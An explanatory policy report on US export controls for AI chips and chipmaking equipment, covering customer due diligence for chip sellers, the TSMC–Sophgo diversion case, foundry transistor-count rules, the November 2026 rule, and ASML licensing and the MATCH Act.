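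Being a new company is, on its own, a weaker warning sign. Most neoclouds, the cloud companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, are young, and many honest ones bought nothing before October 2022. If exporters refused every such buyer, they would leave the market to the large American cloud companies. A red flag requires the exporter to investigate, which for a new company mostly means finding out where its money and its tenants come from.

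### What counts as knowing?

BIS doesn't always have to prove that an exporter knew anything. Our server maker would violate the EAR if it misread the new rule and shipped to Malaysia without a license. Knowledge matters mainly when a control depends on what happens after the sale, or when a company helps with someone else's export.

Since 1996, the EAR has defined knowledge of a circumstance to include "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence" (quoted by the law blog NYU Compliance & Enforcement). BIS can infer that awareness from a company's "conscious disregard" or "willful avoidance" of facts.

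The definition sets no percentage for a high probability, but some cases are clear enough. If the Malaysian buyer tells a salesperson that the servers will go on to Shenzhen, the seller has actual knowledge. If the buyer has power for only 70 of its 250 servers, refuses to name a second site and asks for packaging suitable for another sea voyage, the seller probably has knowledge in the wider sense. A rumor from a competitor would probably not amount to knowledge, but it would be a reason to ask questions.

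Avoidance is deliberate when a company acts to keep itself from learning the facts. BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance gives the example of telling sales staff not to discuss the end use with customers. Lawyers call this "self-blinding", and Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* warns sellers of AI chips against it. A company also can't safely let information stay with one employee, because the BIS guidance warns that a firm can be liable for what an employee knows. Export Law Blog points out that the definition doesn't say when an employee's knowledge becomes the company's.

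Carelessness alone does not count as knowledge under this wording. In 2004 BIS proposed adding a "reasonable person" standard, which would have allowed a company to be judged by what it ought to have realized. Dorsey's *Commerce Extends US Export Control Restrictions* (2025) confirms that the current definition still requires awareness. In practice the difference may be small for a large chip company with an export control team, because the more warnings BIS publishes, the harder it is for such a company to argue that it missed one. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* makes this point about another BIS document from May 2025, which put anyone dealing in certain Chinese chips, including some of Huawei's, on notice that the chips had probably been made in violation of the EAR.

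The definition also helps in interpreting what chipmakers say. In his *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, NVIDIA's chief executive said he believed the company had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it thought was diverting them to China or planned to. He said he had not believed this of Megaspeed, a customer now at the center of diversion allegations. A company's sincere belief is relevant, but it doesn't settle the legal question, because a company can believe a customer is honest as a result of choosing not to investigate warning signs.

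BIS officials have also made clear that they expect companies to investigate before they sell. In June 2026, BIS settled a case against the German company Bosch over about $72 million of sensors and software it had shipped to Huawei and its affiliates without licenses. An official said in BIS's *News and Updates* that Bosch could have avoided the violations with the "increased vigilance" the agency had repeatedly asked for.

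### When a server maker does the exporting

In our example the Taiwanese server maker exports the servers, so it has to apply for the license. NVIDIA delivers its chips within Taiwan to a Taiwanese company, and that sale needs no license if the company has no Chinese parent.

NVIDIA still has duties under the EAR, which forbid anyone to sell, finance, transport or service a controlled item while knowing that a violation has happened or is about to happen. If NVIDIA learns that the server maker plans to ship to Malaysia without a license, it has to stop supplying chips for the order. If it learns that the servers have already been shipped illegally, it must not repair them. A company can also violate the EAR by helping someone else violate them.

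If there are no red flags, a seller generally has no duty under the "Know Your Customer" guidance to verify what its customer tells it, unless a specific rule requires more. NVIDIA can therefore rely to some extent on the server maker's word about the final buyer. This protection against diversion weakens as the chain of sales gets longer. If the server maker sells to a distributor, which sells to a reseller, which sells to the data center, each seller may unknowingly pass on a false statement from the data center.

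Contracts can fill some of this gap. A chip designer can require server makers and resellers to disclose the final user and installation address, refuse sales to undisclosed buyers, and impose the same terms on the next company. It has a good deal of leverage to require this while its chips are scarce. AMD's standard software licenses similarly require users to certify that they will follow US export law and won't release restricted technology to certain countries without authorization. A certification gives the seller evidence and a reason to cut off a customer who lied, but it does little to stop a determined smuggler, who can sign it falsely.

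### After delivery

The exporter generally has to keep its records for five years. For our order, these should include the ownership research, the buyer's answers about power and tenants, and the exporter's reasons for accepting those answers. Without those reasons, the exporter would struggle to show later that it had resolved a red flag rather than ignored it.

The EAR do not generally require a seller to visit its customers after delivery, although BIS can make inspections a condition of a license. In a press release of November 30, 2026, NVIDIA said it would continue "post-shipment verifications at customer sites" to check that products remained where they were permitted to be. It also said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for checking the identity and location of chips.

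A visit can show that 250 servers with the right serial numbers were in a building on a particular day. It gives little evidence of where they were the next month, or who was using them over the network. NVIDIA did not publish how many sites it visits, how it chooses them, whether it warns customers first or how often it finds chips missing. Outsiders need those details to tell whether the program would catch someone diverting chips.

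NVIDIA announced management changes at the same time. It created the post of chief compliance officer, who will report to the chief executive and the board. At the end of November it was still considering outside candidates. A new vice president for global intelligence leads a team with government experience, and a board committee now oversees national security and export controls. Having the compliance officer report to the chief executive and the board may be the most useful change, because the officer sometimes has to block a sale that the sales department wants. NVIDIA made all these changes by its own choice, and AMD, which has the same duties under the EAR, is not bound by any of NVIDIA's promises.

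### Should chip sellers check their customers the way banks do?

American banks must verify who their customers are, watch for suspicious transactions and report them to the Treasury. When most companies open an account, the bank must also identify the people who own at least a quarter of the company. Chip sellers already do some of the same things, but the EAR contain no general duty to report a suspicious buyer. An exporter can turn down our Malaysian company without reporting it, and the company can try another server maker the next day.

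The cost of better checks looks manageable. Banks check huge numbers of customers, many of whom bring in little revenue, while AI chip sales are concentrated in far fewer and larger orders. Spending $100,000 to investigate the Malaysian buyer would add about 0.1% to the cost of an $80 million chip order. Anti-bribery law also offers some precedent, since companies cannot see everything their third-party agents do either. According to NYU Compliance & Enforcement, the US law against bribing foreign officials has used the same "high probability" standard since 1988, and that standard drives companies' efforts to prevent bribes through such agents.

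The US government now allows the sale of certain chips to China under conditions published in the Federal Register. One of them is that the recipient use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely.

Sellers object that they cannot see far enough down the supply chain, and Huang told the Senate that "no company alone can stop smuggling". A bank can watch an account for as long as it stays open, but a chip designer may never deal with the final buyer. Public records may not help much. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said even his government lacked proper records of who was buying AI chips in the country, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). He asked Washington for the importers' names so Malaysia could help enforce the rules. Two weeks earlier, Malaysiakini's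 *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that the country had 117 approved data center projects to notify.

This is a good argument against punishing a designer for every chip that ends up in China, but a much weaker one against requiring checks, because the server maker knows the delivery address and can pass it on. The designer can also compare orders across server makers. If the Malaysian company split its order among five server makers, each would see a request for 50 servers, which one megawatt could power. Only NVIDIA could notice that the site had too little electricity for the combined order, and only if all five had told it who the final buyer was.

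Governments would have to do part of the work. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Senator Tom Cotton (2025) called Malaysia "a high-risk transshipment point" and urged the United States to help Malaysia screen the ownership of new data center companies. A register of those owners would help honest sellers most, since they could check a buyer's claims about itself against an independent source. Requiring sellers to report to BIS would also help, because BIS could then warn the next server maker that the Malaysian company approached.

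## What must TSMC and Samsung find out about the chips they are asked to make?

A foundry's customer is usually the company that designed the chip. Before TSMC or Samsung ships an advanced chip, it has to find out who that company really is and whether the chip is powerful enough to need a US license. Foundries relied heavily on what designers told them about performance until TSMC made AI chips that ended up with Huawei.

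### How TSMC came to make chips for Huawei

TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020 because of US export controls. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor, the Ascend 910B, and found a logic die that TSMC had made. The die matched one that TSMC was making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to the bitcoin-mining company Bitmain. TSMC notified the US Commerce Department and stopped shipping to Sophgo.

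Sophgo denied ever doing business with Huawei, but BIS put it on the Entity List in January 2025. Representative John Moolenaar calls it Huawei's "front company" in a letter quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar: AI Chipmaker End-User Restrictions Undermined by Loopholes* (2026).

Moolenaar's letter says Huawei got "millions" of dies this way in 2023 and 2024. Gregory Allen of the think tank CSIS reported in March 2025 that US officials put the number above 2 million. Lennart Heim, then at the research organization RAND, estimated nearly 3 million. Huawei's next processor, the Ascend 910C, uses two of these dies, so 2 to 3 million could make 1 to 1.5 million processors if none were defective. That is more than Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's total AI chip output in 2025.

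Reuters reported in April 2025, while the Commerce Department was still investigating, that TSMC might have to pay a penalty of $1 billion or more. The law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions, so a $1 billion penalty would require at least $500 million of orders. TSMC said it was cooperating and had not supplied Huawei since September 2020.

In November 2024, before the investigation had ended, the US government ordered TSMC to stop shipping certain advanced AI chips to China, and TSMC told Alibaba, Baidu and others that it would halt their most advanced chips, according to *Further Chip Restrictions on China*. The halt covered designs at 7 nanometers (nm) and below. TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Joins TSMC in Halting 7nm and Below AI Chip Supplies* (2024) relayed a Taiwanese newspaper's report that Samsung had given its Chinese clients a similar notice.

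### What can a foundry tell from a design file?

The designer sends the foundry a file with the exact shapes to print on every layer of the chip. From the file and its own production data, the foundry knows the die's area and roughly how many transistors it holds. An engineer who studied the layout could probably also recognize the large, repeated blocks of arithmetic units that AI chips need, and the connections for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) along the die's edge.

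The chip's TPP is harder to work out because it depends on how fast the chip runs and how many of its arithmetic units the designer switches on. A designer could tell TSMC that a chip will run at 1 gigahertz and later run it at 1.5, which would raise its TPP by half.

A foundry may also have no right to analyze a customer's confidential design file. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the foundry rule that followed the Sophgo case, notes that contracts can forbid this. And the file may describe only part of the product. A customer can receive bare dies from TSMC and have another company join two of them in one package, as Huawei does in the Ascend 910C.

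Before 2025, BIS guidance required foundries to treat any product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors as a red flag and investigate, whatever the customer said about its performance. BIS later found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the limits, and the guidance did not cover those. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* points out that a Chinese company could get a controlled chip made by giving the foundry the wrong classification.

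The commercial signs in the Sophgo case look easier to spot than the technical ones. A little-known designer ordered millions of large AI dies, and TSMC could have asked who would buy them.

### The presumption and how to overcome it

The January 2025 rule reversed the starting point. When a foundry or packaging company wants to export a logic chip made on a 16/14 nm process or a newer one, it must now presume that the chip is a data center AI chip under 3A090.a. BIS based the test on the manufacturing process because the foundry always knows which process it used. The rule gave foundries three ways to overcome the presumption:

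1. The designer is on BIS's approved list or qualifies as "authorized".
2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, and confirms that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
3. A packaging company on a second approved list packages the chip and confirms the same thing.

For chips without HBM, the limit in the 2025 rule rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

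A chip that overcomes the presumption is still subject to the ordinary limits. NVIDIA is an approved designer, which means that BIS trusts it to classify its own chips correctly, but its B300 still needs a license to go to China.

The first approved list had 33 designers, including NVIDIA, AMD, Apple, Alphabet, Boeing, the payments company Block, and Taiwan's MediaTek and Realtek. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country cannot join the list. BIS reasons that such a company could come under heavy pressure to give foundries false information.

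Authorized status was meant for honest designers that BIS had not yet vetted. Until April 13, 2026, a designer qualified if it was headquartered in Taiwan or one of several dozen mostly allied countries, had no parent in Macau or an embargoed country, and agreed to give the foundry certain information. Since then, it must also have applied for full approval, and it loses authorized status 180 days after applying. Under that wording, a startup that applied on April 13 would lose the status on October 10 if BIS had not approved it by then, even if BIS alone caused the delay.

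The foundry must report to BIS every quarter on the restricted chips it makes for authorized designers. Each report gives the designer's name and address, the products and the quantities sold. The foundry must also complete a vetting form on whether the designer is a genuine business, whether anyone in the transaction is on a restricted-party list, whether a freight company is named as the final destination, and whether anybody seems to be overpaying. A worrying answer that the foundry can't explain counts as a red flag. BIS put this duty on foundries because few of them can make such chips, and they work with a far larger number of designers and packaging companies.

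### What packaging companies have to confirm

Packaging companies cut up finished wafers, mount the dies, connect them and test the result. They have a formal role because only the company that does the final assembly knows how many dies the product contains. A TSMC die with 20 billion transistors is below the limit, but a package with two of them is above it.

BIS's first list of approved packaging companies had 24 names, including TSMC, Samsung, Intel and specialists such as Taiwan's ASE and the American company Amkor. The packaging company adds up the estimated transistor counts of all the dies in the package and tells the foundry the total. When it exports a chip itself, it faces the same presumption as the foundry, so it can't treat a die as harmless just because TSMC agreed to make it.

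Take a Shanghai company that designs chips for televisions. It orders a chip from TSMC on the 16 nm process, with a die of 100 square millimeters, and wants the finished chips sent to a television factory in Shenzhen. Under the 2025 rule, TSMC would have worked through the order like this:

- The process is 16 nm, so TSMC must presume that the television chip is a data center AI chip.
- The designer is in China, so it can be neither approved nor authorized.
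- TSMC's 16 nm process fits about 29 million transistors into a square millimeter, so the die has about 2.9 billion, less than a tenth of the limit. If TSMC or ASE packages the chip in Taiwan and confirms the count, TSMC has overcome the presumption.

TSMC could ship without a license after the usual checks on the buyer. It would have needed one if the designer had wanted to take the bare dies to an unapproved packaging company in China.

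### Was 30 billion transistors a good limit?

A transistor count is easy to check but only loosely related to performance. NVIDIA's A100, which TSMC makes on a 7 nm process, has about 54 billion transistors. A chip with 55% of the same circuitry would have just under 30 billion, few enough to pass the transistor test. But its TPP would be about 2,700 and its performance density would match the A100's, which together would put it under 3A090.a. Newer designs get more performance from each transistor. The B300 has 208 billion transistors, so a chip with a seventh of its circuitry would also pass the test, with a TPP of about 8,600.

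Such a chip would still need a license for China, but the foundry would again have to find out its performance itself, which was the weakness in the Sophgo case. A dishonest designer could split a large AI chip into smaller ones, have an approved company package each separately, and connect them on a circuit board. This would cost more and work less well than a single large chip, but Chinese buyers had few better options.

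### Did the rule still apply after May 2025?

The foundry rule was separate from the AI Diffusion Rule but relied on that rule's worldwide license requirement for 3A090.a chips. After the Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a foundry could argue that it no longer needed a license to send an unknown designer's chip to Germany or Singapore, even if it had to presume the chip was a 3A090.a chip.

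In the letter that the House Select Committee on China released on August 10, 2026, its chair, Moolenaar, asked BIS to make clear that foundries still needed a license to send bare advanced dies to unapproved designers outside China. He wrote that many companies already seemed to read the rules that way, but that others could adopt the looser reading or cite the confusion as a defense if BIS took action against them. He suggested that BIS either issue short guidance or write a new rule that formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule and gave foundries their own worldwide license requirement.

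Press coverage was confused too. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reported that the administration had stopped enforcing the foundry rule itself, a stronger claim than any in Moolenaar's letter.

The November 2026 rule answered part of his question. It amended the presumption, which leaves little doubt that foundries have to apply it. But the rule also repealed the worldwide license requirement, so a front company in Germany with a hidden Chinese owner could still be a problem. Its chips would appear to be going to a country where exports need no license, and TSMC would have to find the owner to know that it needed a license. The new duty on chip exporters to look for even partial Chinese ownership also covers foreign foundries.

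### What the November 2026 rule narrowed

The new rule closed the two transistor-count routes to many designers. According to Morrison Foerster, whether a designer can still use them depends on where it is located and where its ultimate parent is headquartered. The Korean article *US Closes 'Fast Track' for AI Chips Detouring Through Southeast Asia* (Lee, 2026) lists the affected places as China, Russia and the other countries in three of BIS's country groups of concern, plus the five countries, including Singapore, that the rule added to the AI chip controls. These designers can overcome the presumption only if BIS approves them, and those with a Chinese parent are not eligible for approval.

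The table shows how this affects our television chip. In every row, the chip is the same, TSMC or an approved company packages it in Taiwan, and the factory in Shenzhen buys it.

| Who designed the chip | Before November 19, 2026 | Since November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MediaTek, an approved Taiwanese designer | No license | No license |
| A German startup with no Chinese parent | No license | No license |
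| A Singaporean company with no Chinese parent | No license | License, unless BIS approves the designer |
| The German subsidiary of a Shanghai company | No license | License |
| A Shanghai company | No license | License |

A Chinese designer can't avoid the license by showing that its chip is for televisions, because the presumption also treats the chip as designed or marketed for data centers. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) notes that foundries can no longer rely on customers' specifications. The 16 nm process is about a decade old, and designers use it for many ordinary products.

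### The shipments that TSMC and Samsung paused

TSMC immediately ordered a halt to affected jobs at 16 nm and below until the customers had US licenses, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in a Reuters report, *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (The Straits Times, 2026). Chinese designers could generally still use its older 28 nm and 40 nm processes, as long as their chips had no HBM or advanced packaging. The presumption doesn't cover chips made on those processes, so TSMC seems to have been more cautious than the foundry rule required. Publicly, TSMC said only that it would comply with the new regulations and that it does not comment on market rumors.

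TSMC also told staff to look more closely at where customers operate, who their parent companies and major shareholders are, who packages their chips and how the chips are shipped. These checks cover orders placed through subsidiaries and intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and Southeast Asia. If TSMC does them well, they should help with the hidden-owner problem, since a front company would need a convincing history as well as a foreign address.

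Samsung paused some shipments too. Park (2026), in the Korean article *Samsung and TSMC Halt Some Advanced Chip Shipments to China*, relays a Financial Times report that named the Chinese customers as Kunlun, the AI chip unit of the search company Baidu, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Samsung did not stop everything it makes for them, and the size of the pause is unconfirmed. Faisal (2026), in *TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China*, cites a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC also put some non-Chinese designers' shipments on hold while it checked whether they complied.

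One of Reuters' sources said some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7 nm process until November 19, though Reuters could not verify how they got it. If the source is right, the January 2025 rule had left an opening for AI chips, and BIS had good reason to close it.

### What the rule costs honest Chinese designers

Most of the chips that Chinese companies design on these processes are not meant for AI data centers. An industry source told the Financial Times that Washington would probably license consumer smartphone chips, but that waiting for the licenses could seriously disrupt production.

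The Shanghai television company also competes with MediaTek, which can sell an equivalent chip to the same factory in Shenzhen without a license. A factory manager who wants reliable deliveries therefore has a reason to switch, even if BIS eventually approves every application from Shanghai. Packaging companies may lose work too. Lee reports concern in South Korea, which has six of the 24 approved companies, because small designers without BIS approval had been using the packaging route.

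China's leading foundry, SMIC, could gain from this. SemiAnalysis forecasts that SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026 will far exceed what Huawei's AI chips would need. Chinese designers of phone and television chips who leave TSMC could fill part of the remaining capacity, and their orders would help pay for SMIC's next generation of technology. But if SMIC produces less than forecast, they could compete with Huawei for wafers, so China's AI chip supply could rise or fall as a result.

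The best defense of the new rule is that neither TSMC nor BIS can reliably tell an honest Chinese designer from the next Sophgo. A license application at least lets US officials see who is ordering what before the chips leave Taiwan. This is a strong argument for requiring licenses for large chips, but a much weaker one for our television chip, because TSMC can count its 2.9 billion transistors and no known design reaches a restricted level of performance with so few.

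BIS could have lowered the transistor limit instead of closing the route to every designer in these countries. Even a chip as efficient as the B300 would need about 5.5 billion transistors to reach a TPP of 1,600, the lowest score at which any processor limit applies. With a limit of 5 billion, TSMC could package and ship many television and car chips without a license, while AI chips would still need one. The most advanced phone chips would also need one, since they have well over 10 billion transistors. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until January 19, 2027, so foundries and designers can still propose such a limit.

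## Which machines may ASML and other toolmakers sell to China, and may they repair them?

ASML may not sell its EUV machines or its newest immersion DUV machines to China. It can sell some older immersion models there with a Dutch license, and it still repairs many of the machines it has delivered there. SMIC makes China's most advanced chips on these older machines, so some members of the US Congress want to stop the sales and restrict the repairs. Their bill, the MATCH Act, was still pending in early December 2026.

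### How an older machine prints an advanced chip

The finest line that a lithography machine can print in one exposure depends on its light and its lens:

line width ≈ k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes the range of angles over which the lens collects light, and k accounts for everything else in the process. Engineers can get k down to about 0.3. Immersion DUV machines use 193 nm light and put water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35 and lets them print lines about 43 nm wide. Standard EUV machines use 13.5 nm light with an aperture of 0.33, for lines about 12 nm wide. The finest lines on a "7 nm" chip are really about 20 nm wide, so an EUV machine can print them in one exposure but an immersion DUV machine cannot.

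SMIC gets around this with multi-patterning, exposing the same layer several times so that each set of lines falls between the previous ones. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, counts more than 80 lithography steps in a modern 7 nm chip. An immersion machine has to repeat the dozen or so most critical layers two to four times. The report cites estimates that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40–50% more than TSMC's, with as few as 20% of the chips working.

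Every extra exposure has to line up with the ones before it. Engineers call the alignment error overlay. SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps in the New China Lithography* gives an overlay of 1.5 nm for ASML's NXT:2100i, an immersion machine from 2022. Regulators use overlay to decide which immersion machines to control.

Lithography machines are the hardest equipment for a fab to replace because no other supplier is comparable to ASML. In etching and deposition, several foreign companies compete and Chinese ones are catching up. According to James, Chinese fabs bought 35% of their equipment from domestic makers in 2025 but only 18% of their lithography equipment, and most of that domestic lithography equipment was for older chips and packaging.

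### What ASML needs a license for

| ASML equipment | Dutch license required | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | Since before 2019 | None |
| Immersion DUV, NXT:2000i and newer | Since September 2023 | Blocked in practice |
| Immersion DUV, NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i | Since September 2024 | Possible, depending on the buyer |
| Certain measuring and inspection tools | Since April 2025 | Depends on the license |

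The 2023 Dutch rule covered immersion machines with an overlay of 1.5 nm or better, and the 2024 rule extended the limit to 2.4 nm. Japan has required licenses for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment since July 2023. Both countries acted after reaching an informal agreement with the United States in January 2023. The three governments have never published its details.

The Dutch government decides what leaves the Netherlands, but the US government also has some authority over the same machines. In October 2023, BIS claimed jurisdiction over any ASML NXT:1970i or NXT:1980i lithography machine bound for an advanced Chinese fab if it contained any controlled American parts. BIS made an exception for machines that the exporting country controlled itself, so when the Dutch added the two models to their own list in 2024, ASML began applying to the Dutch government for permission instead of the US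 government. BIS also extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking tools in December 2024, but it exempted exports from the Netherlands, Japan and about 30 other countries. The Dutch government therefore controls these sales partly because BIS exempts them from its own rules.

Suppose a Chinese foundry that isn't on a US blacklist orders an NXT:1980i to make 28 nm chips for cars. The Dutch government can license the sale if it believes the foundry. But the same machine can make 7 nm chips through multi-patterning, and the foundry could switch to those after delivery. TSMC had a similar problem with Sophgo, because the legality of the sale depended on what the customer said.

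### Who may repair a machine already in China?

Fedasiuk and Torres say that DUV machines need specialized maintenance about every six months, and that ASML often does this work at the Chinese fab. Dutch licensing covers the listed machines and their software and technology, so a software update or a set of technical instructions can need its own license. Washington controls parts that come from the United States. For example, ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes light sources in California and needs a BIS license to send a replacement to an advanced Chinese fab, whatever the Dutch decide.

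American toolmakers face stricter limits. In October 2022 BIS barred Americans from supporting advanced chip production in China, and ASML told its US staff to stop serving Chinese customers. A year later BIS exempted Americans who work for companies headquartered in allied countries. If an etching machine breaks down at an advanced SMIC fab, California's Lam Research generally needs a license to fix it, while Japan's Tokyo Electron may be able to fix a similar machine without one.

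### China bought ahead of the rules

James gives the figures for 2024 to 2026 below, and the earlier ones are from ASML's annual reports.

| Year | China's share of ASML's machine sales |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 14% |
| 2023 | 29% |
| 2024 | 41% |
| 2025 | 33% |
| 2026 | About 20% (expected) |

The share nearly tripled in the two years after the US rules of October 2022, while the Dutch were still adding models to their list. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that Chinese companies bought about 90 immersion machines in 2024, or 70% of all those ASML sold. ASML said the share rose because it had been filling fewer than half of its Chinese orders and was catching up. Chinese companies could also have been stockpiling, since a company that expects a ban has good reason to order more than it needs.

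China's purchases from ASML have fallen less sharply since 2024 than its share of ASML's sales, because ASML's other sales have grown so fast. ASML forecast in July that its revenue would rise from €32.7 billion in 2025 to between €43 billion and €45 billion in 2026. If the percentages for both years apply to total revenue, China's purchases fall by less than a fifth, from about €10.8 billion to about €8.8 billion, while its share falls by about two-fifths.

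### Did controls on American toolmakers just move the sales?

The House Select Committee on the CCP, which Moolenaar chairs, obtained sales data from ASML, Tokyo Electron and the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. The five make 80–85% of the world's chipmaking equipment. According to the committee's report, *Selling the Forges of the Future*, China spent $38 billion on their products and services in 2024, which was 66% more than in 2022 and 39% of the companies' combined revenue.

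The toolmakers depended on China to a similar degree. In 2024, Applied got about 37% of its revenue there, Lam 42% and Tokyo Electron roughly 44%. But the committee found that their customers differed greatly. As Washington tightened controls on the American firms, ASML and Tokyo Electron substantially increased their sales to Chinese companies on US restricted lists. The American firms complain, with some reason, that their foreign competitors got the business.

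The committee also found that Lam may have moved some sales from restricted companies to newer Chinese companies that replaced them, which BIS restricted only later. The investigation did not look for illegal conduct or accuse any of the five companies of breaking the law. BIS has separately penalized Applied over shipments to SMIC. The sales pattern suggests that blacklisting individual fabs limits their purchases but does much less to limit China's total.

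Controls on a whole class of machine have worked better. No Chinese company has an EUV machine, which raises SMIC's costs and lowers its yield and transistor density. China wanted to build its own tools long before the controls. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* recounts that a 2015 government roadmap called for domestic immersion DUV machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. China missed the DUV date by more than a year. Some critics say that the controls also push China to build its own tools, and domestic makers' share of Chinese fabs' purchases did rise from about 10% to 35% in three years. The controls probably helped these toolmakers most by giving Chinese fabs a reason to buy products they would otherwise have rejected.

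### Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC need permission too

Three foreign chipmakers run large fabs in China. Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, SK hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and flash memory in Dalian, and TSMC makes 16 nm and older logic chips in Nanjing. The US controls of October 2022 would have cut them and their Chinese competitors off from American tools, so BIS gave the three foreign companies one-year permissions.

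In October 2023 BIS made Samsung and SK hynix "validated end-users", and it later did the same for TSMC's Nanjing fab. BIS vets a factory once, and suppliers can then ship it approved equipment without a license for each order. The status had no expiry date, so the companies could plan purchases years ahead.

BIS withdrew it at the end of 2025. The agency said it would license what the fabs needed to keep running but not what they needed to expand or upgrade, and it expected about 1,000 extra license applications a year. US officials then avoided much of that paperwork by approving supplies for all of 2026 in advance. The companies can keep working under this system, but a fab that needs a new American approval every year is a risky investment. The system also gives Washington leverage over South Korea and Taiwan that has little to do with China.

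### What the MATCH Act would change

The MATCH Act would make the Dutch and Japanese choose between adopting American-style controls and having Washington impose them. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), the version introduced on April 2, US officials would list the chipmaking tools that China cannot yet make in volume at comparable quality. The list would have to include:

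- every immersion DUV machine, whatever its overlay;
- tools that etch and fill vertical connections through a chip, which HBM makers need for their stacks;
- two further kinds of tool, for etching at very low temperatures and for depositing cobalt.

No Chinese-owned fab could buy these tools or have them serviced. Our foundry, which makes 28 nm car chips, could not buy a new NXT:1980i or get repairs for any it already had. Advanced fabs would lose access to nearly all foreign equipment and servicing that US law can reach, and so would any facility tied to SMIC, Huawei, the foundry Hua Hong, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, or a Chinese toolmaker. Servicing includes repair, calibration, software updates, training and remote troubleshooting. Existing fabs that remain foreign-owned, such as Samsung's in Xi'an, would be exempt.

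The MATCH Act would give allied governments 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, and US officials could extend that once, by up to 90 days. After that, the United States would apply its own controls to the allies' machines. It could claim jurisdiction over any machine containing a chip presumably made with American technology, which must cover nearly every modern machine. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out that no later president could undo these controls alone, although the bill as introduced would expire after five years.

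The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill on April 22. The vote was 36 to 8, according to *MATCH Act* (2026), a page on the bill-tracking site wtfvote.us. Congressional leaders later agreed to attach the bill to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, also gave his approval on December 3, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Days later, Democratic senator Ruben Gallego said the proposal was still too broad and might have to wait until 2027, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported.

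Faisal also writes that negotiators softened the servicing rules, so that ASML would need US permission to service restricted tools instead of being banned from servicing them. The effect depends on how officials would review the requests. The April text also required a license, but officials would have had to refuse every application. If the final text drops the mandatory refusal, the next administration could allow nearly all repairs or almost none.

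### Why the Dutch object

ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, has said that a full servicing ban could cut the company's revenue by 14–15% and its operating income by 16–17%, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). The lost revenue would equal nearly three-quarters of what ASML expects to sell in China this year. Repairs alone are unlikely to bring in that much, so the estimate presumably includes new machines that customers wouldn't buy if ASML couldn't install or maintain them. ASML could also face legal trouble in China, whose blocking rules are meant to stop companies from complying with foreign sanctions.

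The Dutch government mainly objects to the US deciding what ASML may sell. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the bill goes "far, far too far" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). He planned to lobby in Washington on December 9 and 10. His government prefers to judge each export separately. Dutch and German politicians also ask why ASML should give up its Chinese customers while Washington lets American companies sell some AI chips to China.

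The complaint about double standards is fair, but it doesn't show that the controls are a bad idea. The case for judging each sale separately is weaker than it sounds, because it assumes officials can predict what a fab will do with a machine that may run for decades. As a compromise, Fedasiuk and Torres suggest controlling every machine whose measured performance makes it suitable for advanced chips, whoever the buyer is. This would exempt some machines that the MATCH Act covers, but not the NXT:1980i, the one China wants most.

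### Would a repair ban work faster than a sales ban?

A sales ban would work slowly because Chinese fabs already have many machines. *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* (Chiu, 2026) estimates that China uses 343 DUV machines for advanced chipmaking. IO+ reports that CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough machines for three years of expansion.

SMIC also seems to have enough immersion machines. One that never stopped could make about 2.4 million exposures a year, so the 90 or so that China bought in 2024 could make 216 million. If a 7 nm wafer needs 80 patterning steps, and 12 of them take four exposures each while the rest take one, it needs 116 exposures. Running half the time, the 90 machines could process about 930,000 wafers a year, even if every exposure required an immersion machine. That is more than the roughly 720,000 such wafers that SemiAnalysis forecast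 SMIC would be able to process in 2026.

A repair ban would affect all 343 machines at once. IO+ says that without ASML's maintenance, the share of working chips would start to fall within 12 to 18 months. Adding the 150 days that allies would get puts the start of that decline roughly a year and a half to two years after the bill became law. A repair ban would therefore take effect faster than a sales ban, but the estimate is hard to check because no government has ever cut off a large, working fleet of lithography machines.

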